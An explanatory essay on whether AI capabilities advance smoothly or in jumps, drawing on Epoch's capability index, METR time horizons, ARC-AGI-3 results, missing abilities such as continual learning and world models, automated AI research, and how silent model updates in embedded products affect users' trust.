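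The fitted acceleration begins five months before the first reasoning model, probably partly because of the method. The two lines have to meet, so they cannot represent a jump. When scores jump in the autumn, the closest fit steepens in the spring. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the research behind the index, adds that a real acceleration might be more continuous than any single breakpoint suggests.

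Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped the requirement that the lines meet. It compared eight kinds of curve, including a single line, an exponential, a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date, and two independent lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data and measured its error in predicting later models, mainly those released within the next six months. They then repeated the test as they added more data.

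The two independent lines predicted best on three of the four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. But on each measure alone, some smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well, so the data don't rule out a gradual speed-up.

As of September 2026, Epoch's trend lines for the ECI rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The reasoning line began in September 2024, 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, a lead of about nine months at the non-reasoning rate. By June 2026 it was 18.2 points above the non-reasoning line extended to that date. The initial jump therefore accounts for about a quarter of the difference, and the steeper slope for the rest.

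### What else changed in 2024

Epoch is cautious about the cause. Over the same few months, developers began to use more computing power when models answered questions, did more RL after pretraining, and released models that write out their reasoning. These changes overlapped too closely to separate the effect of RL from the others using the trend.

The September table also suggests that RL was not the whole cause, because progress among non-reasoning models sped up too, at about the date of Epoch's breakpoint. The best non-reasoning score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by 10.0 points in the next 11 months, up to GPT-4.5. The size of this change is uncertain because the interval around GPT-4's score is wide, and Epoch fits a single line to these models, which averages over the change.

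The index may also overstate how broad the acceleration is. The three measures on which progress sped up lean toward programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and outcome-reward RL works best. Epoch found no acceleration on the fourth, an index based on WeirdML, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their RL at such restricted conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

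### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability in a more natural unit, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The figures here come from a table of METR's results up to late 2025 in Epoch's analysis of the 2024 acceleration.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | November 2019 | about 2 seconds |
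| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 30 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 91 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes |

From GPT-2 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the horizon doubled about every 190 days. From then until Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled about every 120 days. Epoch's fit shows a 40% acceleration beginning in October 2024.

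The trend shows a clear change of slope but almost no jump at o1. Its horizon was 0.41 of a doubling above the previous best, equal to 77 days of progress at the older pace. It came 56 days after the previous best, so it was about three weeks early. The step looked much larger to anyone who used only OpenAI's models, because the November 2024 version of GPT-4o had a horizon of 9 minutes, less than a quarter of o1's. Anthropic had already closed most of that gap with a model that Epoch classes as non-reasoning.

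The two measures therefore show different amounts of progress over the same six months. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 12.7 points gained between June and December 2024 would correspond to about two and a half doublings, but the horizon only a little more than doubled. Benchmarks with checkable answers, on which o1 improved most, probably account for much of the jump in the index.

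METR's time horizon has become less useful since then. It had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026, according to the website Globaia, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are less reliable. The uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.5, whose interval runs from under two hours to more than twenty. The time horizon therefore can't show whether the trend became steeper again during 2026. Globaia also describes an assessment, published on 5 November 2026, in which METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has about doubled. That might be a second change of slope, but METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

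### A leap on one test in 2026

Progress in 2026 looks quite different on a single new benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March. It is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but the best AI score at the time was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July, ARC Prize measured 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, a software vendor's review, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September under the benchmark's standard interface.

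OpenAI's Astra scored close to the ECI's trend. Epoch's trend line, fitted to record-setting models released up to June, projected a score of 165.3 for 3 September, the day Astra's release began. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives its score as 166. Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method in November 2026, according to *Our latest work*, and scores differ by about a point between editions, so the gap is too small to mean anything.

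Steady progress on the ECI can look like a sudden jump on one benchmark and a gradual rise on another, because scores rise faster with ECI on some benchmarks than on others. To go from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on the first ARC-AGI benchmark and about 35 more on WeirdML.

However, the slope of ARC-AGI-3 would have to be extreme to explain the rise in scores on its own. In Epoch's formula, each ECI point raises the log odds of a score s, ln(s / (1 − s)), by the benchmark's slope, α. The score rose from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 62.7% for Astra, which is an increase of 5.8 in log odds. The ECI rose by about 11 points between the two models, so α would have to be about 0.53, two and a half times the first ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21. With a slope of 0.21, the same 11 points would have raised the score to only about 5%. Either ARC-AGI-3 is exceptionally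 steep, or the models improved at this kind of task much faster than they improved in general.

The second explanation fits Astra's uneven results on other tests. MindStudio gives Astra's score on Terminal Bench 4.0, which tests long command-line tasks, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports its performance on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use.

| Measure | Earlier model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
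| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) | 62.7% |
| Terminal Bench 4.0 | 55.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) | about 57.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 72.6% |
| ECI | 164 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 166 |

Lee also calculates the index for individual subjects. Astra's score of 170 in mathematics was a record, but its 164 in software engineering was three points below Claude Fable 5.1's score, so its lead on the combined score was small.

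On the OpenAI launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls Astra's result a meaningful step change and says that Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. MindStudio reports that ARC Prize limits this description to interactive reasoning and doesn't treat a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence. The result can't be converted into years of progress, because the benchmark was only six months old and scores had started near zero. The July score does show at least one large intermediate step.

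Newer models show the same mixture of large and small gains. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The gain on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, was smaller, from 56.3% to 69.9%. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. By OpenAI's figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

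*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two models, which led the ECI at the time, and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A model can thus leap ahead on one benchmark, or even set a record on the ECI, and still produce work that an employer would not accept.

### One model in two harnesses

Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text a model can draw on when it chooses its next action. Among other things, this harness preserves the model's reasoning between steps. Both tests used the same model, so the extra 37 percentage points came from the software around it. In log odds, this gain is slightly larger than the entire rise from 0.5% to 62.7%, although scores so close to the maximum are a poor guide to ability.

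A plausible explanation is that a player without its earlier reasoning has to work out the rules again from the record of its moves. Under the multiplying rule, improving memory alone should produce a large gain if memory was the weakest part of the system.

The scores don't show how much the same harness would help a weaker model. MindStudio objects that OpenAI's launch chart compares Astra's 99.9% with the scores of older models tested under less favourable conditions. A fair test would run an older model in both harnesses too. If the older model also came close to 100% with OpenAI's context management, the harness would account for most of the improvement. If it gained little, the model and the harness would be complementary, like AlphaGo's policy network and rollouts.

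MindStudio also argues that the higher score may be closer to real use if products such as ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, normally preserve reasoning between steps. In that case, users already had the better combination, and the standard harness understated what they could do with it. Anyone who tracks progress has to use the same harness throughout. A series that switched from the standard harness to OpenAI's in September 2026 would show a jump from 30.2% to 99.9%, and more than half of that jump would come from the switch.

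## Combinations not yet achieved

Researchers often mention three abilities that people have but leading AI systems in 2026 still lack: learning continually after release, predicting the consequences of actions, and remembering things over weeks or months. If lacking one of these limits everything else a model can do, adding it could produce a jump in capability under the multiplying rule, provided it arrived nearly complete.

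### Learning after release

A language model's parameters stop changing when its developer finishes training. Users can put new information in the prompt, but the model learns nothing lasting from it. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, considers this a basic defect. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview by Sequoia Capital, he calls the skilled use of language "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". The figure is his impression, and it doesn't indicate how quickly AI could gain the rest. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build AI that keeps learning from its own experience.

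The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new makes it worse at what it learned earlier. This can happen with only two parameters. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so it correctly answers 1 for the input (1, 0). It is then trained on a new example, where the correct answer for (1, 1) is 3. The model predicts 1, and ordinary training corrects the error by raising both parameters equally, to 2 and 1. The new answer is now right, but the old input gives 2 instead of 1. Leaving w₁ alone and raising w₂ to 2 would have made both answers right.

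The difficulty is knowing which parameters to leave alone. Sutton proposes giving each parameter its own step size, which determines how far one example can move it, and having the network learn these sizes as it trains. Most would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few parameters. He would combine this with continual backprop, an algorithm he and his colleagues published in *Nature*. It works like ordinary training but keeps adding units with random parameters, because a network loses its initial variety as it trains. Sutton thinks forgetting is entirely curable and hopes to combine the two methods within a couple of years.

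Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use this cure, rather than add it to an existing one, because the network has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. He also expects the new approach to perform worse than current models before it performs better, and thinks the large laboratories are too tied to their products to accept that. If he is right, continual learning could satisfy two premises of the argument for a jump, since nobody would be using a weak version and the ability would arrive in a new system instead of through small additions to an old one. Byrnes makes a similar case for a brain-like design. But Sutton and Javed haven't yet shown that their cure works in a large model, and they have a commercial interest in claiming that it will, because they are building a company on it.

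Weak versions of continual learning exist. Javed cites Tab and Composer, two models made by the programming-software company Cursor. As he understands it, Cursor updates its models on batches of data collected from many users, which avoids the damage caused by training on single examples. He gives no figures for how much the updates help. He objects that the method is inefficient for a user who wants to teach a personal copy of the model something specific.

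*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) addresses a related weakness, that pretrained models use data inefficiently when learning from a small set of documents. The method converts the documents into a larger, more varied set of synthetic text and trains the model on it. This lets the model update its parameters from limited material, but it still requires a separate round of training.

Developers could improve on these methods gradually by making the updates more frequent and more personalized. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which models are fine-tuned on recent work every week, then every day, until a more elegant method replaces this one. Continual learning would therefore arrive gradually if batch updates can keep improving, but in a single step if, as Javed thinks, it requires starting over with a new approach.

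### Predicting the consequences of actions

Yann LeCun puts more weight on a different missing part, the world model. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview in *Daedalus*, he defines it as a system that predicts the next state of the world from an estimate of the current state and an imagined action. A machine with such a model could plan for new situations by searching for actions that lead to the desired result. LeCun thinks a pure language model can't do this. He calls generating many answers and choosing the best a very primitive form of search.

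Predicting video is much harder than predicting text. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, and most details of a real scene are unpredictable anyway. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E turns each observation x into a short abstract description, and a predictor P forecasts the next description from the current one and the action a. Training reduces the distance between

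P(E(xₜ), aₜ) and E(xₜ₊₁).

The encoder can thus drop unpredictable details, such as the movement of individual leaves, but it can also drop too much. If it gives the same description of everything, the prediction is always perfect but the system has learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse, and preventing it is the main difficulty of the method.

Researchers at Meta, where LeCun then worked, applied the design to robots in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran and colleagues, 2025). They trained the system on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how to pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. The system is a working world model, but only for short, simple manipulations.

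Sutton agrees that AI lacks the ability to learn a model and then plan with it, and says the field has no examples. MuZero is an obvious counterexample, since it learned a model of each game and searched within it. Javed's narrower claim is more defensible: no system plans with abstractions it has discovered for itself, comparable to an athlete's private names for parts of a movement.

Language models may also be acquiring some of this ability without a new design. To succeed on ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra had to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Those games are far smaller and more precisely defined than a kitchen or a factory, so the result doesn't refute LeCun's claim about the physical world. But it does mean a better world model would compete with systems that already predict some consequences of their actions.

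LeCun expects progress to take many steps. He says the field needs a few conceptual breakthroughs, including layered models whose higher layers drop more detail and predict further ahead. He dismisses the idea that a small team working in secret could produce human-level AI, because the problem is too hard for any one group to have all the good ideas. Adoption could be much faster than the research. LeCun recalls that within 18 months of the first papers showing that deep learning improved speech recognition, practically every speech recogniser on mobile phones was using a neural network.

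### Long-term memory

A model can store information in its parameters, in its context, or in notes that the harness saves and returns later. Changing the parameters risks making the model forget what it learned earlier. The context eventually fills up. Notes can last indefinitely, but someone or something has to decide what to write down.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025) why he thinks notes will not be enough. He imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next. No student would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became. He reports the same problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which condenses a long session into a summary. Afterwards it often reversed an improvement that he and the model had worked out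 together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

Small losses add up when a program repeatedly summarises its own notes. Suppose it does this every 30 minutes, and each summary keeps a given detail with probability 0.9. After 16 summaries in an eight-hour day, the detail has a 0.9¹⁶, or 19%, chance of surviving. If each summary keeps it with probability 0.99, the chance is 85%. A modest improvement in summarising could therefore turn a program that loses most details over a day's work into one that keeps most of them, and a user who saw only the finished work might call that a jump.

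Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 from OpenAI's context management suggests that better memory can have a large effect, but the benchmark's games test memory within a task, not over months of work. Weak versions of each existing method are already in use, including longer contexts, summaries and saved notes, so memory seems the least likely of the three abilities to arrive in one step.

In an October 2025 interview with Patel, Andrej Karpathy compared the abilities AI still lacks to missing parts of a brain. He likened the transformer to the cortex and language models' reasoning to the prefrontal cortex, but saw no obvious counterpart of the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form lasting memories. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought AGI was at least a decade away. According to the introduction to Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*, he considers the problems solvable but difficult, and expects AGI to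 blend into the 2% annual economic growth of the past two and a half centuries. His forecast implies progress in many steps, although the brain comparison might suggest that each missing ability could be added whole.

### Patel's two forecasts

Patel argues in his June essay that people are useful mainly because they build up context and learn from their mistakes, and less because of their raw intelligence. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to use language models for his podcast, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks and still hired a person, who would improve with feedback. He thought that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work.

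He expected "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once developers solved the problem. Copies of one model could do different jobs and pool what they learned, so a single AI would in effect learn every job at once. But in the same essay he predicted that a broken early version would come first, because laboratories have an incentive to release innovations quickly. He therefore expected plenty of warning before the sharp rise in value.

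By December 2025, Patel expected continual learning to develop gradually. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) compares it to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that this ability could be powerful, and developers have been improving it ever since. Patel predicted that laboratories would release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He also expected that the first laboratory to make progress would not gain a runaway advantage, because rivals would see from the product how the feature worked and copy it.

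The two forecasts are compatible if the value of continual learning rises faster than the ability itself. An assistant that retains half of the corrections it receives may be worth little to an employer who still has to check all its work, while one that retains nearly all of them could replace a worker. In-context learning may be a misleading precedent, because it was useful even in its early form.

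The history of reasoning models supports Patel's point about copying, since DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. That history gives less support to the idea that early versions prevent jumps, because o1 scored one to four years ahead of the trend on the ECI despite having weaker predecessors.

His assumption that laboratories release innovations quickly is also uncertain. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep for internal use any models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, and a fifth expected public release. The most common reason given for secrecy was that a release would help competitors, and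 the most common reason for release was the need for revenue and investment. The interviewees weren't asked about continual learning, but a model that learned on the job would be especially valuable for research.

Some of Patel's critics think existing methods will be enough. In a reply to the June essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that people learn on the job by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. Current AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each experience, but he considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports a similar split among company leaders. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had cited some evidence against Patel's view.

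Greenblatt also gives a reason to expect a jump if someone found a method that learned as much as a person does from each experience, using the same amount of computation. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, about 3,300 lifetimes' worth. The hardware to make such a method vastly superhuman would therefore already exist. He expects developers to automate AI research before their systems learn as efficiently as the best human learners, and to make up for inefficient learning with more data and computing power.

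### AI research as a source of combinations

AI systems that do AI research might find useful combinations faster than people can. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of methods, since n methods give n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples.

| Methods | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 |

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman modeled economic growth as a process in which people produce new ideas by combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. In his model, the number of possible combinations eventually outgrows any economy's capacity to develop them. After that, growth depends on how many ideas people can test and turn into something usable.

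Suppose a laboratory can run 50 serious experiments a year. It could test every pair of ten methods in under a year, but testing every pair of twenty methods would take almost four years, and testing every triple would take about 23. An AI that only proposed more combinations would make no difference, but one that could write the code for each experiment faster or pick out the promising combinations would help. If 2% of random combinations worked, 50 experiments would find one on average. With an AI that raised the share of tested combinations that worked to 6%, they would find three.

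Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, who disagreed about how far AI can do this. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, which is close to Weitzman's limit. Computing power came up as a constraint in 11 interviews. The sample is small and probably not typical, since 25 of the 182 invited researchers took part and some were invited because they had published on self-improving AI.

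Experiments already use most of the available computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. AI can use some of that power better. Yang reports that an AI searched through more configurations of learning algorithms than human researchers could explore by hand.

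Automated search could also miss the combinations that matter most for a jump. A program that keeps a change only if it improves results on a short test will reject any method that makes results worse at first, as Javed expects his method to do. It can also miss parts that help only when combined, as can a researcher who adds one part at a time.

Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give AI that ability. A co-author of *AI 2027* disagreed in a reply to the June essay. He predicted that AI able to outperform human programmers would speed up research so much that an innovation expected in 2032 could arrive in the same year as that AI. He also gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as humans do by the end of 2028. Patel's objection is weaker for methods that are easy to test. Researchers can measure forgetting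 by retesting a model on old tasks, so an AI could search for ways to prevent it without being able to learn continually itself.

Cunningham and colleagues examine when this kind of research would become self-reinforcing. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and more research produces better algorithms. With human labour and computing power held fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if a 1% improvement in algorithms leads, through this loop, to a further improvement of more than 1%. From the available data, they calculate that this would require each additional point on the ECI to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual effect since coding agents appeared is about 9% per point, though it has been rising. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), who both worked on the paper, call the calculation very loose and say they can't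 rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A temporary spurt is also possible. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes overall training 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a hundred times as efficient raises the overall gain to just under 2, which is the limit however much that process improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as running models more efficiently, and less with new architectures. The combinations that Sutton and LeCun want are closer to new architectures.

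Higher economic output could keep the loop going by paying for more research and computing power. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated from the start, so it doesn't show how close full automation is.

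Faster research would first appear as a steeper trend, because developers would still build weak versions of each combination before strong ones, but outsiders might not see the weak versions. If a laboratory made two years' worth of progress in three months and released only the final model, the public trend would show a jump of 1.75 years, even if every step had been small.

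## What embedded AI implies for users

Most people meet a new AI model inside a product they already use. Embedded AI is AI that a company builds into a product or service so that people use it without choosing it or noticing it. The computer scientist Mark Weiser described this idea in *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), where he wrote that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear" into everyday life. His example was writing, which appears on street signs, shop fronts and sweet wrappers. People read it without deciding to and without giving it "active attention".

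AI is becoming less noticeable in the same way. Phones shorten notifications, search engines write an answer above the list of links, and office programs offer to draft email replies. The model behind such a feature can change while the interface stays the same. *The Silent Engine Swap*, a guide for people whose AI tools change without warning, lists an OpenAI announcement from July 2026 that GPT-5.6 had become the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs.

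Combining abilities makes AI easier to embed. When speech, vision, language and action were separate systems, users had to adapt to each one, for example by typing a query or finding a command in a menu. A model with all four can take a spoken request, read the screen and operate the program itself, so a company can add it to a product without asking users to learn anything.

Embedded AI also has to be reliable, or people will keep noticing it. Suppose a voice assistant must hear a request, understand it and carry it out, and each step works 90% of the time. Multiplying the three rates gives a 73% success rate, so someone who makes 20 requests a day runs into about five failures. If each step works 98% of the time, the success rate is 94%, and that person runs into about one failure a day. People can easily forget they are using a tool that fails so rarely, and they are more likely to miss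 its remaining errors.

### Who knows they are using AI

In late 2024, Gallup asked nearly 4,000 American adults whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week. Of these, 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% weren't sure. Gallup also asked about six common kinds of product: voice assistants, navigation apps, weather forecasts, social media, streaming services and online shops. Maese reports in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* that 99% had used at least one that week. Half of the people who had answered no had used five or six. Gallup (2025) announced in January that almost two-thirds of Americans didn't know they used AI.

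That conclusion depends on a broad definition. Gallup counted any computer system that does tasks normally requiring human intelligence, so a person who checked a weather app and reported no use of AI counted as unaware. Many of those people may mean something narrower by "AI", as other surveys suggest. According to Brookings' *How are Americans using AI*, 57% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they interacted with AI at least several times a week, but only 33% had ever used a chatbot. In a 2025 YouGov survey, 28% said they used AI tools weekly. Pew's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* found that many Americans recognise common uses of AI, but fewer can identify all six in its survey.

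Not having to know about AI is also an advantage. In Gallup's survey, 46% of adults under 30 said they used AI weekly, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Weekly use was 47% among people with a degree and 31% among those without one. If AI came only as a separate product that people had to find, pay for and learn, younger people and those with degrees would probably benefit more. Embedded AI helps people who have no interest in it. A navigation app gives everyone the same route, and a phone that reads aloud and takes spoken requests is even more useful to people who can't read small print or type easily.

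### Upgrades that nobody has to adopt

With embedded AI, an improvement can reach every user on the same day. AI Impacts uses the term "deployment scaling" for the argument that cheap copying could cause a jump. It replied, using the audio player as an example, that each copy replaces something only slightly worse and that people switch gradually.

When AI is embedded in a program, users can all get a better model at once instead of switching gradually. Suppose a new version of a program is ten points better on some measure, and a tenth of its users install it each month. The average quality users get rises by one point in the first month. If the program runs on the company's servers and the company replaces the model there, the average rises by ten points overnight. The AI people use has then improved faster, even though the best AI in the world has not.

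The other half of the reply, that the old version was only slightly worse, holds as long as companies update their products often. Epoch's trend for reasoning models is about 14 ECI points a year. A product that gets a new model every three months would improve by about 3.5 points with each update. A product that kept the same model for two years would improve by about 28 points in one update, more than twice the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1. Its users would experience a jump even if the best models had improved smoothly.

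The reply also fails if the technology itself has already jumped. AI Impacts accepts that if human-level software had appeared when the group was writing, it would have spread quickly to a great deal of hardware because it would have been so much better than anything already running there. A related argument is that finding a good design probably takes more computing power than training one system, and training takes more than running it, so whoever succeeds could run vast numbers of copies straight away. Here too, AI Impacts expects a jump only if the new design is much better than usual or already very powerful.

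AI Impacts focuses on overall capability. But an AI system can get slightly better overall and still become much worse at the particular things a user has learned to trust it with.

### How a better tool can produce worse decisions

People who work with a tool for long enough form a rough mental model of when it is right and when to check. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses AI to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. She doesn't know this and may now make wrong decisions about some of them.

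For example, suppose a tool makes 10 errors in 100 cases, all of a kind that its user has learned to check, so the user catches them all. An update cuts the errors to 6, but all 6 are in cases where the user trusts the tool. Uncaught errors rise from 0 to 6, and the user still spends time checking the 10 cases that the tool now gets right. The effect depends on how much the user had learned.

| Old errors the user caught | Uncaught before the update | Uncaught after it |
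|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 of 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 of 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 | 6 |

The update helps users who never checked for errors but harms the most attentive users, those who had caught more than four of the old errors.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game. Online workers labelled 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or pay for a perfect answer and gain nothing on that object. Accepting every answer also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

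Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. The workers' scores improved when the update introduced no new kinds of error, but otherwise they were lower than they would have been with the old, less accurate Marvin, because the workers had to relearn Marvin's weaknesses. A worker who knew exactly when to trust the old Marvin would earn 3.2 cents per object on average. If all the errors then moved to objects on which this worker trusted Marvin, the same strategy would earn 0.2 cents.

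Scores recovered as the workers learned the new pattern, but the game showed them the correct result after every object. It also let them buy a perfect answer whenever they were unsure, which few real users can do.

To measure the problem, Bansal and colleagues defined a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right.

In the example with 100 cases, C is 84/90, or 93%. Ordinary retraining can produce a much lower C. The researchers trained classifiers on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and found scores between 40% and 76% on predictions of reoffending, loan default and death in hospital. Every retrained classifier was better overall than the one it replaced.

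Updates to language models also introduce new errors. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies negative flips, which are answers that were right under the old model and wrong under the new one, and finds no single warning sign that works everywhere. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* cites evidence that a prompt suited to one version of a model may do worse or fail entirely with the next, and notes that little research exists on how people adjust.

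### Whether users notice a change

In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) tested whether people can tell that a model has changed. They asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs using face recognition. Each person searched for eight photographs, and each search used either a 2017 model or a 2021 model, chosen at random. The older model returned 378 possible matches on average, while the newer one returned 20 and ranked the correct matches much higher.

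After each search, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous search. They were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They said the model had changed 57% of the time when it had and 62% of the time when it hadn't. They did rate the newer model as more accurate without knowing which one they were using, so they could sense a difference in quality but couldn't trace it to a change of model. Participants were looking for changes, so someone who is just trying to finish a document presumably notices less.

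A changed model can also affect more important things than a list of photographs. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, 2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional thinking, reports that the same model service completely reversed its behaviour between two tests two months apart.

The closest experiments with language models concern how people learn whether to trust an assistant, not what happens after an update. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people discuss difficult questions about science, logic and probability with a language model. Without telling participants, the researchers had instructed the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation later trusted the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable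 one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded participants 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, which the researchers treat as no real difference.

Trust in the assistants also began high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. This is a problem for embedded AI because many products never show whether their answers were right. Someone who reads only a summary of an email will usually not find out what the summary left out.

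People often don't change their estimate of an AI's reliability, even after clear feedback. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each answer, participants learned whether the AI had been right and used a slider to estimate how reliable it would be in future. In 67% of cases, the estimate didn't change. When it did, the change was close to what an ideal reasoner would make. Biswas and colleagues caution that people may have changed their minds slightly without bothering to move the slider.

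Their standard for ideal reasoning also shows why it matters whether users know about an update. If someone starts with an estimate p that is worth S earlier cases, then after c successes and f failures the estimate should be

(S × p + c) / (S + c + f).

Suppose a person has used a tool 200 times and found it right 90% of the time. Overnight, the company replaces the model with one that keeps failing at this person's work. If the person believes the tool is unchanged and updates rationally, their estimate of its accuracy will fall below 80% only after 26 failures in a row. If they know the model has changed and treat the old record as worth only ten cases, their estimate will fall below 80% after two. Even careful users will keep trusting evidence about the old model if nobody tells them it has been replaced.

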